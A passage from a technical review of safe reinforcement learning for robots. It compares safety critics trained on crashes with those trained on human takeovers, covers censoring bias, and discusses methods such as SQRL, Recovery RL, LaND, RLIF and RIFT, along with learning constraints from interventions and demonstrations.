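where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that $\pi$ picks there. A failure scores 1, and any other step scores $\gamma$ times the expected score of the step after it. Training applies this rule to recorded steps again and again, so that, unlike EIL's score, the critic carries a crash back to the actions that led to it. With $\gamma = 1$ the critic gives the probability of a later failure, and with a smaller $\gamma$ distant failures count for less.

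A low discount factor can make a warning come too late. Suppose the car approaches a wall at 2 m/s, covers 0.2 m per step, and follows a policy that never brakes. Its score $n$ steps before the wall is then $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a filter that rejects any action scoring above 0.2 first rejects "keep speed" at 6.2 m from the wall. With $\gamma = 0.8$, it first rejects it at 1.4 m, which is too late because the car needs 2 m to stop. The score also depends on the policy. If the car will brake fully from the next step on, keeping its speed for one step at 4 m from the wall scores 0.

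To train a critic on takeovers, one sets $I(s)$ to 1 where a takeover begins and ends the run there. The equation stays the same, but the score now predicts the supervisor's takeovers. If she always takes over at 3 m, a car at 4 m is 5 steps from a takeover and, without her, would be 20 steps from a crash. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a takeover critic scores it at 0.77, and a crash critic trained without supervision scores it at 0.36. The takeover critic therefore warns earlier, and usually early enough to act, since the robot could still avoid the obstacle in 397 of the 440 interventions in McPherson and colleagues' study. However, it also warns about anything else that makes the supervisor step in.

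### A thousand approaches to a hazard

Suppose a robot approaches a hazard 1,000 times under supervision. The numbers here are invented, and the example ignores discounting.

| | Would have crashed without help | Would have been fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor takes over | 48 | 252 | 300 |
| Supervisor does nothing | 2 | 698 | 700 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The log covers 1,000 approaches, with 300 takeovers and 2 crashes, so a critic trained on takeovers estimates the risk at 30% and one trained on crashes estimates it at 0.2%. Without supervision, the robot would crash in 5% of approaches, so the first estimate is too high by a factor of 6 and the second too low by a factor of 25.

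The 0.2% crash rate is correct for the robot and its supervisor together, but wrong for the robot alone. The error grows as the supervisor gets better. If she had caught all 50, the crash critic would have learned to predict no crashes from the hazard.

The takeover critic's 30% is a poor probability estimate, but the critic may still be a useful alarm. If it reproduced her decisions exactly, it would flag 48 of the 50 dangerous approaches and raise 252 false alarms. The crash critic, by contrast, has only two examples of danger to learn from.

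When the supervisor takes over at 3 m and brakes, the log records what happens after braking, but not what would have happened if the car had kept its speed. Without that outcome, the Bellman equation alone can't give the critic a value for "keep speed" at 3 m. A neural network will still produce a number for that action, but it has to extrapolate from other situations.

Medical severity scores have the same problem. Dyagilev and Saria (2015) explain in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* that scores trained on later adverse events are biased, because treatment prevents some of those events. Such scores generalise poorly when treatment habits change. Their method instead learns to rank patients' states by severity and requires the score to change smoothly over time. For sepsis, it was better than leading clinical scores at ranking severity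 and at detecting adverse events early. Ranking does not require a correct probability, but a filter that has to keep risk below 1% still needs one.

### Estimating the crashes that never happened

The two critics are extremes of a more general rule. Let $q$ be the probability that the robot would have crashed if the supervisor had not taken over. The training target for each step is then

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot crashes,}\\ q & \text{if the supervisor takes over,}\\ \gamma\, Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

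Setting $q$ to 0 treats every takeover as a safe ending and gives 0.2%. Setting it to 1 treats every takeover as a crash and gives 30.2%, since the two real crashes count as well. The true average of $q$ is $48/300 = 0.16$, which gives $0.2\% + 0.16 \times 30\% = 5\%$. Ideally $q$ would also vary with the state, because some takeovers prevent a crash and others only save time.

One way to estimate $q$ is to treat takeovers as censored data. Statisticians call an outcome censored when observation stops before it could occur, as when a patient leaves a study. *Data mining for censored time-to-event data* (2014) predicts heart disease from health records in which many patients drop out. It gives extra weight to patients who resemble the dropouts but stayed, and finds that ignoring censoring makes predictions grossly miscalibrated. The simplest version of this weighting assumes that dropping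 out has nothing to do with the disease. Applied to the 1,000 approaches, it would give $2/700$, or about 0.3%, but the equivalent assumption fails here because the supervisor takes over where she sees danger.

The paper suggests relaxing that assumption by modelling the censoring as a function of the risk factors. Suppose the 50 dangerous approaches were all fast ones on a wet floor, the log records speed and wetness, and no other approach had both. She took over in 48 of these 50, and the other two ended in crashes. Each crash is then weighted to represent 25 approaches, so the estimate is 50 crashes in 1,000, which is correct. But the estimate depends on just those two crashes. If she had caught all 50, there would be nothing to weight, and if she had reacted to a noise that the log doesn't record, the estimate would fall back to about 0.3%.

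Simulation can supply the missing outcomes. A researcher can save the simulator's state at each takeover, restart from it without the human, and count the crashes. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FailPoint-X*, used such restarts with robot arms, though to study recovery from task failures. They saved the states at which a robot policy's attempts had started to go wrong, then restarted the unchanged policy three times from each of 240 of these states. It completed the task in 22.2% of the restarts. The policy acts partly at random and each restart came with a fresh time limit, so a state that led to failure once did not always do so again. Estimating $q$ for a single takeover therefore requires several restarts. It also requires an accurate simulator, which for a car in traffic must include the reactions of other drivers.

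Another remedy is to collect failures in advance, somewhere they do little harm. A thousand unsupervised approaches to a foam wall would produce about 50 crashes, 25 times as many as the supervised log contains. The critic then learns $q$ from uninterrupted runs, which works if the robot behaves similarly near the real wall.

The labels can also be combined with less work. Suppose an expert reviews 50 randomly chosen takeovers and judges that 8 prevented a crash. The estimate of $q$ is then 0.16, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.26, which gives a crash rate of roughly 2% to 8%. Based on the log alone, the crash rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 30.2%. The narrower range is reliable only if the expert's judgements are accurate, which restarts in a simulator could check.

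### Learning from failures

Three methods from 2020 train their critics on failures that the system can detect automatically, such as a fall or a toppled block, and none uses a supervisor's judgement.

| Method | Source of the failures | What happens to a risky action | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL | A practice task where failures are tolerable | The agent draws a safer one from its own policy | A walking robot fell in about 5% of training episodes, a third of the rate without a critic |
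| Conservative Safety Critics | The agent's own failures as it learns | The same, with risk deliberately overestimated | Up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods |
| Recovery RL | Violations recorded beforehand | A separate recovery policy takes over | 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method |

SQRL, from Srinivasan and colleagues, trains a safety critic on the agent's failures in a practice task, then uses the critic to protect the agent in a harder task. Their simulated four-legged robot practised at 0.3 m/s before learning to run at 0.4 m/s. At each step the system draws several actions from the policy and discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. If all of them exceed it, the system takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

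If a reckless early policy generated the practice data, the critic rates even cautious actions as dangerous, because reckless ones followed them. SQRL therefore trains the critic on recent runs in which the critic was already filtering the actions. The resulting estimates are less pessimistic, but they are correct only for an agent that keeps the filter.

The threshold controls how much risk the agent takes. In a navigation task, a short route to the goal crossed a narrow bridge between two lava pits. With a threshold of 0.05 the agent walked around the pits, and with 0.2 it crossed the bridge. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares SQRL's learning rule with the exact answer for a simple system with a position and a speed, much like the car. The critic identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. A designer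 who doesn't know the exact answer would have to find a good threshold by trial and error.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filtered policies stay within the risk limit if the critic is perfect and the practice data cover everything the agent meets later. The agent fell in 5% of episodes, which shows that the real system did not meet those conditions. In a third task, rotating a cube with a robot hand, SQRL dropped the cube least often, but an agent without a critic did the task better.

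Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, do without the practice task. Their critic starts untrained, so they make it err on the side of caution by adding a term to its training loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\,\sim\,\text{log}}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\,\sim\,\pi}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

Minimising this term lowers the estimated risk of actions in the log and raises it for actions the current policy would choose. Actions that the policy favours but the log rarely contains therefore get higher risk estimates than they would from the data alone.

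The extra term could help with takeover logs. At 3 m from the wall, the log shows the supervisor braking where the policy would keep its speed, so the term would raise the estimated risk of keeping speed even without a recorded crash. But it would also raise the estimated risk of the policy's action when the supervisor took over out of impatience. Bharadhwaj and colleagues did not test the term on takeovers because their agents had no supervisor.

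Their filter also adapts its threshold to recent experience:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \text{recent failure rate}),$$

where $\chi$ is the tolerated failure rate, 3% in the main experiments. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If failures rise above 3%, the threshold becomes negative, and the agent simply takes the least risky action it has drawn. In five simulated tasks, including pushing a block and walking on four legs, this cut failures substantially. It did not eliminate them, even with $\chi$ set to 0, because an untrained critic has to see some failures before it can predict any.

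In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) collected failures before learning started. For the navigation tasks, they placed the agent in various spots and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which an arm had to pull one block out of a group, they guided the arm towards the block and added random noise to its movements once it was close. The critic trains on these records to estimate the risk of failure. A task policy pursues the reward unless the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, in which case a recovery policy picks actions that lower it.

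The critic's early training mattered more than its later updates. In the block task, performance dropped sharply without the recorded violations, but much less when the critic stopped learning during the task. A thousand recorded steps worked about as well as 20,000. Over three runs with a surgical research robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method.

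These ratios make the method look slightly better than it is. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method to maximise successes per violation, and when violations are few, a small change in their number can change the ratio a lot. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had not responded well enough to avoid it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could call a human supervisor in these cases, so that a critic trained on failures would trigger takeovers.

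### Learning from takeovers

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) started from disengagement records, which robot developers already have. A person with a remote control followed a small wheeled robot along pavements and switched off its autonomy (a disengagement) when the robot hit something, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do so. The person then steered it back and switched autonomy on again. This happened 1,926 times over 17.4 km, about once every 9 m.

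LaND uses a neural network, rather than the Bellman equation, to predict the probability of a disengagement at each future step directly from a camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands. The robot compares many sequences, picks the one whose predicted probabilities have the lowest total, carries out its first command and plans again. If a disengagement cuts a recorded sequence short, the method fills the remaining steps with random actions and further disengagements. This assumes that nothing the robot did could have helped, which is equivalent to setting $q$ to 1 in the earlier formula.

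On 2.3 km of new pavements, the robot using LaND travelled 87.5 m on average before a disengagement. A robot trained to imitate the good stretches of the same data averaged 13.4 m, and one trained with an earlier reinforcement learning method averaged 2.0 m. When Kahn and colleagues retrained LaND on runs from another 1.3 km, its average there rose from 101 m to 218 m, although this test used the same pavements as the extra training.

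This is strong evidence that takeovers can teach a robot to navigate, but weaker evidence that they teach it what is dangerous. The test measured disengagements, which the robot had learned to avoid, and the paper doesn't count collisions separately. A robot that turned into an empty driveway received the same label as one that drove into traffic. The predicted probabilities are also too high, as with HIRL's reweighted blockers, because half of every training batch contained disengagements. This doesn't matter when the robot only compares routes.

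The value network in Peng and colleagues' EGPO was also a takeover critic, but its labels came from a program with fixed standards rather than, as in LaND, from a person who had to judge whether a failure was coming.

Some systems estimate risk in order to request a takeover. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, train a critic $Q_G$ to estimate the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal, and define

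$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q_G(s,a).$$

The robot asks for help when this risk is high or when it is in an unfamiliar state. The human hands back control once the robot's proposed actions resemble hers and the risk has fallen below its usual level.

This risk measures task failure rather than harm. An arm stuck in an empty corner has a risk near 1 although it endangers nobody, while a robot that knocks over a vase on its way to certain success has a low risk. Discounting widens the difference by raising the risk when the goal is far away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that is sure to succeed in 100 steps has $Q_G = 0.37$ and a risk of 0.63.

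The user chooses what share of time steps should trigger a request for help, and the method sets the threshold so that this share of past states lies above it. With a share of 1%, even a very reliable robot asks for help in its riskiest 1% of states, so the threshold doesn't mark a fixed level of danger. This suits the method's purpose of rationing a person's attention. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best method, the robots did 80% better and the people did 58% better at their own task. But a critic of this kind can't serve as a safety filter without a separate measure of harm.

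### How early a critic warns

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a critic to estimate whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay on its feet for the next $H$ steps. They label every recorded state within $H$ steps of a fall as unsafe, so $H$ sets how early the critic should warn of a fall to leave time to act. Of these states, those further from the fall get less weight, since the robot might still have recovered from them.

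For the car at 2 m/s, a horizon of 5 steps would give a warning at 1 m, too late to stop. A horizon of 10 steps would give one at 2 m, just in time if the filter brakes by itself. If the labels were takeovers at 3 m, the same 10 steps would give a warning at 5 m. A designer with takeover data can therefore use a shorter horizon, but the warning time then depends on when the supervisor tends to take over.

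Ju and colleagues compared their critic with SafeFall, an earlier method for predicting falls, while random pushes disturbed the robot. The robot took 50 steps a second.

| Terrain | Critic | Average warning before a fall | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Receding-horizon | 30 steps (0.60 s) | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| Flat | SafeFall | 12 steps (0.24 s) | 16.8% | 1.6% |
| Uneven | Receding-horizon | 25 steps (0.50 s) | 17.6% | 6.1% |
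| Uneven | SafeFall | 17 steps (0.34 s) | 24.8% | 1.3% |

The earlier warnings came with about four and a half times as many false alarms. Some of the difference is by design, since SafeFall only needs to trigger a protective fall, while the new critic is meant to keep the robot upright. The paper also reports about 62% accuracy for both critics on flat ground, which is hard to reconcile with such low error rates, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

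The critic worked best when it looked 25 steps ahead. With a horizon of 50 steps, it became so cautious that the robot performed worse, especially on ground unlike its training terrain. The paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5 steps, however, so it isn't clear which value produced the comparison with SafeFall. The average warning of 30 steps is longer than both 5 and 25, so at least some warnings came before the state would have been labeled unsafe.

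### The missing comparison

None of these papers compares a critic trained on crashes with one trained on takeovers from the same runs. *FailPoint-X* comes closest, with 629 recorded failures of a single robot policy and 2,823 attempts by a human operator to rescue it. But the procedure had the operator take over at ten random moments around the start of each training failure, so the records show how a person recovers but not when she would have chosen to intervene.

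Li and colleagues trained a critic on both failed attempts and human recoveries, with a reward of +1 at the end of a successful recovery and −1 at the end of a failed attempt. They used it to choose which recorded actions the robot should imitate. The resulting policy recovered from 53.5% of the main test failures, against 51.9% for one that only copied the human recoveries, a difference well within the margin of error. The critic also failed a check the team had set in advance, because on average it gave more weight to the robot's actions around failures than to the human's recoveries. Training on both kinds of data therefore doesn't guarantee a good critic. Copying the recoveries also lowered success from normal starting positions from 43.9% to 14.0%, partly because the robot had picked up the operator's slower movements.

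*Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated robot to fit windows into openings with 2 mm to spare, and records an installer's takeovers and the final result of each attempt in one log. The installer chooses when to take over, but whether the window ends up in place after a takeover partly reflects the installer's skill.

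A proper comparison would need a simulator that can save and restore its state. Several people, told to take over only for danger, would supervise the same robot near a hazard, and the simulator would save the state at every takeover. The experimenters would then run the robot from each saved state without the human, perhaps 20 times, and record how often it crashed. They could train four critics on the supervised log: one on its crashes, one on its takeovers, one that treats takeovers as censored, and one that uses the restarts from a small sample of takeovers to estimate $q$.

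The experimenters would test all four critics on the same fresh set of unsupervised runs. They would compare each critic's predicted crash rate with the real one, then set the thresholds so that every critic raised the same number of false alarms and count the dangers each one missed. Without that adjustment, the takeover critic would look safer just because it warns more often. They should also repeat the test with bolder and more cautious supervisors, since a crash critic should get worse as its supervisor gets better at preventing crashes, while a takeover critic should do worst when its supervisor steps in needlessly.

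## What interventions leave undetermined

Even a critic that predicted every intervention perfectly would not determine how the agent should behave. Suppose a supervisor in the spacecraft game Lunar Lander stops the craft only when it descends fast near the ground. The agent can avoid every intervention by landing gently or by hovering high up until time runs out, but only landing gently completes the task. If the agent has never landed gently, the supervisor's log also fits two different rules, one against fast descents and one against going near the ground at all.

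### Policies as points in a polytope

Pronovost and colleagues' analysis from February 2026 shows how large this ambiguity can be. It describes a policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state, its state-action visitation frequencies:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a \mid \pi).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy's expected intervention rate is then

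$$I(d^\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

Since $\phi$ does not depend on the policy, the rate is linear in the frequencies. If the agent takes a risky action twice as often, that action contributes twice as much to the rate.

The agent has to enter each state as often as it leaves it (with an adjustment for starting states and discounting), which limits the possible frequencies. These constraints are linear equations, so the possible frequencies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape with many dimensions. A linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum on a face, which may be a corner, an edge or a larger flat side. All the policies whose frequencies lie on that face cause equally few interventions.

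Suppose the lander makes only one decision, whether to hover, descend slowly or descend fast. Each policy is a point in a triangle with these three choices as its corners. If the supervisor always stops a fast descent and nothing else, the intervention rate is the probability of a fast descent. This rate is zero along the whole edge from "hover" to "descend slowly", so every mixture of the two avoids intervention equally well.

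How informative her interventions are depends on how much the true task reward $r^*$ varies across the face of fewest interventions, $\mathcal{D}_{\min}$:

$$\varepsilon = \max_{d,\,d' \in \mathcal{D}_{\min}} \Big|\sum_{s,a}\big(d(s,a)-d'(s,a)\big)\,r^*(s,a)\Big|.$$

Any policy on the face is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one there. If landing earns 1 and hovering earns 0, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and her interventions don't show which to choose. If she also intervened to prevent hovering, only the slow descent would remain on the face and $\varepsilon$ would be 0. She wouldn't have to intervene every time, because stopping even one hover in ten makes hovering worse than landing.

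A better way of choosing among the remaining policies can't replace the missing information. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if the face contains more than one point, any fixed choice is wrong for some task. For example, landing is wrong if the craft's job is to photograph the surface from above.

### Actions that lead to an unavoidable stop

The face also excludes some actions that don't trigger an intervention. In the car example, holding speed until 5 m was such an action because it made a later intervention unavoidable. For the lander, cutting the engine high up is another, because the craft may be falling too fast to slow down by the time it nears the ground.

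If some policy avoids every intervention, one can find all the excluded actions by working backwards. The procedure first removes every action the human might stop, then repeatedly removes every action that could lead to a state with no actions left, until nothing changes. A policy avoids all interventions exactly when it uses only the remaining actions. Gusts make this test severe, because even a one-in-a-million chance of an unavoidable stop excludes an action. If gusts can force a stop from any state, no policy avoids every intervention, and the face contains the policies with the lowest intervention rate, which is above zero.

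Demonstrations are similarly ambiguous. Qadri and colleagues point out that an observer can't tell from a safe expert's demonstrations which states are failures and which only lead to failure, because the expert avoids both.

### Why avoiding interventions can be enough

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trains an agent with a reward based only on interventions, which is −1 for the step before an intervention and 0 for every other step. Any steps the human controls after intervening also enter the training data, but the agent doesn't have to imitate them. The idea is that people can often recognise a mistake without knowing the best way to correct it.

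In simulation, the probability that a programmed supervisor intervened was typically 95% when the agent's action was worse than the supervisor's by more than a tolerance $\delta$, and 5% otherwise. The supervisor chose its own actions using a separate policy that could be poor. On three tasks with a robot hand, a walking robot and a hopping robot, RLIF averaged about 97 points, where 100 is a reference expert's score. HG-DAgger, which imitates the supervisor's corrections, averaged 46. In the hopping task, a supervisor that scored only about 15 produced an agent that scored 108.

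When the supervisor intervened at random, RLIF's average fell to 64, and its result in the walking task with a weak supervisor fell from 103 to 19. Random interventions carry no information about which actions are bad, so whatever the agent did learn presumably came from the actions the supervisor took while in control.

The method also worked when a real person supervised a robot arm learning to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. The arm succeeded in every test after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, and succeeded 95% of the time after seven rounds.

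Luo and colleagues prove that, if interventions follow their model, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most the supervisor's own shortfall plus

$$\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of the time that the agent's action differs from the supervisor's. The supervisor's shortfall is the smaller of the shortfalls in its driving and its judgement. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon = 1$, a tolerance of 0.1 adds 10 points out of a possible 100, and a tolerance of 1 adds all 100, which makes the guarantee empty.

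The model also assumes that the supervisor intervenes for poor progress anywhere, so she would intervene if the agent hovered. A supervisor who reacts only to danger would let it hover. Every policy that avoids her interventions then has a total reward of 0 under RLIF, so the learning algorithm determines which of these policies the agent learns. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a common type, adds a small bonus for random behaviour and so prefers the most random policy that avoids interventions.

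Interventions for slowness, like the commuters' takeovers, contaminate the safety labels, but they also make the log informative about the task. A supervisor who objects only to danger gives cleaner safety labels but less information about what the agent should do instead. Ainsworth and colleagues avoid this tradeoff because their agent also receives a task reward, so the emergency stops don't have to specify the task.

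### Staying close to a prior policy

A robot that people already use has a policy that does roughly the right thing. Pronovost and colleagues use this prior policy, $\pi_0$, to choose among the policies that avoid interventions. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

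The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The weight $\omega$ is small, so avoiding interventions takes priority and the prior determines what that leaves open.

With a single decision, the solution has a simple form:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{-\phi(a)/\omega}.$$

Suppose the lander's prior gives hovering a probability of 10%, slow descent 60% and fast descent 30%. With $\omega = 0.1$, the factor for fast descent is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, while hovering and slow descent keep their 1:6 ratio. RLIF corresponds to a prior that gives all three actions equal probability.

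| Action | Prior | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| Descend slowly | 60% | 50% | 86% |
| Descend fast | 30% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

RLIF removes the dangerous descents but lands less often than the prior did. RIFT turns most of those descents into landings.

RIFT provably causes fewer interventions than the prior, unless the prior already causes as few as possible, but it isn't guaranteed to perform the task better. As $\omega$ approaches zero, the method behaves as if the reward were $\log \pi_0(a\mid s)$ within the constraint, so it rewards the agent for actions that are likely under the prior. This helps only where those actions suit the task, and if the prior mostly hovered, RIFT would mostly hover too.

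Pronovost and colleagues confirmed this with a prior they trained only to avoid interventions. The prior succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed its success rate because the prior contained no information beyond what the interventions provided.

### Tests with simulated supervisors

The main experiments used Lunar Lander, Half Cheetah (a two-legged runner) and Bipedal Walker. The priors were trained to imitate a near-optimal policy and varied in skill. A program ended the episode whenever the agent's action was worse than the optimal one by more than a threshold $B$. For Lunar Lander, $B$ was 1 for highly informative interventions and 5 for weakly informative ones.

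RIFT outperformed RLIF in all three environments, most clearly when interventions were weakly informative and the prior was good. In Half Cheetah, the RIFT agent ran faster than the RLIF agent, which bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

The team also supervised the lander with simple rules that applied only in dangerous situations, much like the supervisor at the start of this section. Under a rule based on descent speed and height, the RLIF agent avoided interventions by staying away from the ground, while the RIFT agent learned to land. RIFT still failed in some runs under a rule about horizontal movement, because the lander crashed in ways that the rule didn't cover. When the team made the descent rule so strict that it would also stop the expert, the RIFT agent landed more slowly than either the expert or the prior, and sometimes circled round for a second attempt.

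Further tests added delays, missed interventions and false alarms. The delay is the number of steps between when an intervention is needed and when it happens.

| Condition | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| Delay of 8 steps | 27% | 100% |
| Delay of 32 steps | 1% | 99% |
| 99% chance of missing the cue at each step | 20% | 95% |
| False alarm in about 80% of episodes | 47% | 92% |
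| False alarm in about 99% of episodes | 59% | 61% |

Missed interventions do little harm to RIFT. If the supervisor misses a share $p$ of bad steps, the average penalty shrinks from 1 to $1-p$, but it still falls on the same actions. False alarms are worse because each one ends the episode and hides what would have followed.

The results tables don't list the prior's own success rate, so they don't show how much of the 99% came from the interventions. A method that stays close to a good prior will look robust to almost any damage to the signal. RLIF's results also varied widely between runs, with margins of error up to 27 percentage points.

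What the agent learns also depends on how the algorithm records a stop. Unlike the agent in Wagener and colleagues' method, RIFT's agent still counts the estimated value of the next state after a stop, as if the episode had continued. When Pronovost and colleagues treated stops as the end of the episode instead, the agent learned to avoid them above all else, even with the intervention penalty set to zero, and its success rate collapsed.

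All of the supervisors were programs, and Pronovost and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no experiments with people. Training took 2.5 million steps, which a person would need about 69 hours to watch at ten steps a second. The experiments therefore support the theory about what interventions determine, but they don't show that RIFT is practical with a human supervisor.

### The opposite error in demonstrations

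Constraints inferred from interventions can be too loose, as with the hovering lander, while those inferred from demonstrations tend to be too strict. Suppose an expert always lands slowly, although a faster descent would save fuel. She must have had a reason to give up that reward, so a constraint is a plausible explanation. She also never hovers, but the reward already explains that, because hovering wastes fuel.

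*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions that a cost function must satisfy to explain an expert's behaviour. An action the expert never takes must be costly if it would have earned more reward than her own behaviour, since otherwise she could have done better. If it would have earned no more, it doesn't need an extra cost. Many cost functions satisfy these conditions, and the argument only works if the learner knows the reward and the expert pursues it well.

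In practice, learners often forbid hovering as well. Kim and colleagues trace this to the way the algorithms search for a constraint, which they describe as a game. One player trains a policy to maximise reward under the current constraint. The other picks the constraint that penalises this policy most relative to the expert, and the two steps repeat. Many training algorithms encourage random behaviour, so the policy has some chance of visiting every state it can reach. The second player can therefore increase the policy's relative penalty by forbidding every state the expert didn't visit, whether or not it is dangerous.

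*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) had already posed the problem of finding one constraint shared by several tasks. Kim and colleagues extend the game to several tasks, each with its own reward and policy, and one constraint that every expert must satisfy. A corridor that one expert never uses may be on another's route, in which case forbidding it would penalise the second expert.

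One test of this used a maze where a simulated four-legged robot could walk through the walls at a cost of 1 per step. The experts had ten different goals and avoided the walls. A constraint learned from one goal wrongly ruled out open areas, which would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them, or taking the strictest, also failed. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks together roughly recovered the real walls, and the policies matched the experts in reward and safety. The experts were trained programs rather than people. The test goals were the same ten used in training, so the experiment didn't measure performance on a new goal.

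On single tasks, limiting the form of the rule also helped. When Kim and colleagues allowed only a straight boundary in the robot's position, their method recovered the true boundary almost exactly after ten rounds. Their adaptation of the 2018 method missed it by 0.311 on the same scale, and the resulting policy broke the rule far more often than the expert did. They had to change the 2018 method's search to run it on such a long task, so the comparison may not be fair to the original.

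Even data from many tasks rarely determines a constraint completely. The constraint cuts through the same kind of polytope that describes interventions, and the experts' policies have to locate the cut. Kim and colleagues' guarantee of recovering the exact constraint requires as many distinct experts as there are state-action pairs. The constraint must limit what each expert does, and no expert's policy can be a mixture of the others'. A 10-by-10 grid with four moves would require 400 experts.

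They consider this too demanding and instead prove a guarantee for the average new task drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. With 1,000 candidate constraints, their inequality requires about 2,100 tasks to estimate every candidate's average cost to within 0.1 per step with 95% confidence. Ten tasks were enough in the maze, which suggests that the bound is very conservative. But when Qadri and colleagues ran the same method on about 200 tasks around one round obstacle, it still made errors, which they attribute to areas the experts rarely visited. Adding tasks took a lot of computation because each one required training a full policy.

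*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses this approach to train control barrier functions. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) also build on it in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. They learn a model of how the robot moves from safe demonstrations and use it to generate nearby behaviour that would have received more reward. This generated behaviour serves as the unsafe data, so the robot never has to carry it out. In simulation, the learned constraints were more accurate and led to safer behaviour than those from earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets. The method still assumes that the expert gave up reward only because of the constraint. Lindner and colleagues need no reward function, but they treat behaviour outside the range of the demonstrations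 as unsafe.

### Combining stops, silence and demonstrations

Each kind of evidence excludes different rules, provided that the supervisor is attentive and consistent.

| Evidence | Rules it excludes | What it leaves open | Typical error if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stop | Those that allow the behaviour leading up to it | Which action was at fault and what to do instead | The agent avoids the task |
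| Silence | Those that forbid the step she let pass | Whether she approved or wasn't looking | Missed danger |
| A demonstration | Those the expert breaks and, if the reward is known, those that would have let her earn more | Whether less rewarding behaviour is safe | Harmless behaviour is forbidden |

Suppose the rule for the lander is a speed limit near the ground. The supervisor stops a learner that descends at 4 m/s, so the limit is below 4. She lets another descend at 2 m/s, so the limit is at least 2. When she flies the craft herself, she lands at 1 m/s. If she descends as fast as the rule allows to save fuel, the limit must be 1, which contradicts her decision not to stop the learner at 2.

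She may have been distracted, or she may care less about fuel than the algorithm assumes. But Expert Intervention Learning's good-enough region suggests a more ordinary explanation, that people tolerate behaviour they wouldn't choose themselves. In that case, she prefers 1 m/s but enforces a limit between 2 and 4 m/s. An algorithm that combines demonstrations with interventions needs a separate margin for each, or it will treat the supervisor's driving style as a safety rule.

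## How learned constraints hold up in new situations

A learned rule can fit its training log well and still fail when the agent keeps training, a different agent uses the rule, the task or surroundings change, or someone else becomes the supervisor. All four changes produce distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. Further training of the same agent is the one change that pushes behaviour towards the rule's mistakes, although it sounds like the mildest of the four.

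### How training finds the gaps

Test error is ordinarily calculated on the assumption that the test cases come from the same source as the training data. Suppose the log contains 100 equally common kinds of dangerous action, and the learned constraint catches 99 of them, missing 1% of dangerous actions. If an untrained agent tries each kind once in 1,000 episodes, one dangerous action gets through.

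Each blocked attempt brings a penalty, so after training the agent tries the 99 blocked kinds of dangerous action a tenth as often, or about 10 times in 1,000 episodes. The remaining kind brings no penalty, and if it also earns extra reward, the agent may end up using it in half of all episodes. The agent would then make about 510 dangerous attempts in total, and 500 would get through. The miss rate would rise from 1% to 98% even though the constraint hasn't changed.

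More generally, suppose the constraint misses a share $p$ of the dangers in its data, and training makes the missed dangers $k$ times as common relative to the caught ones. The new miss rate is

$$\frac{pk}{pk + (1-p)}.$$

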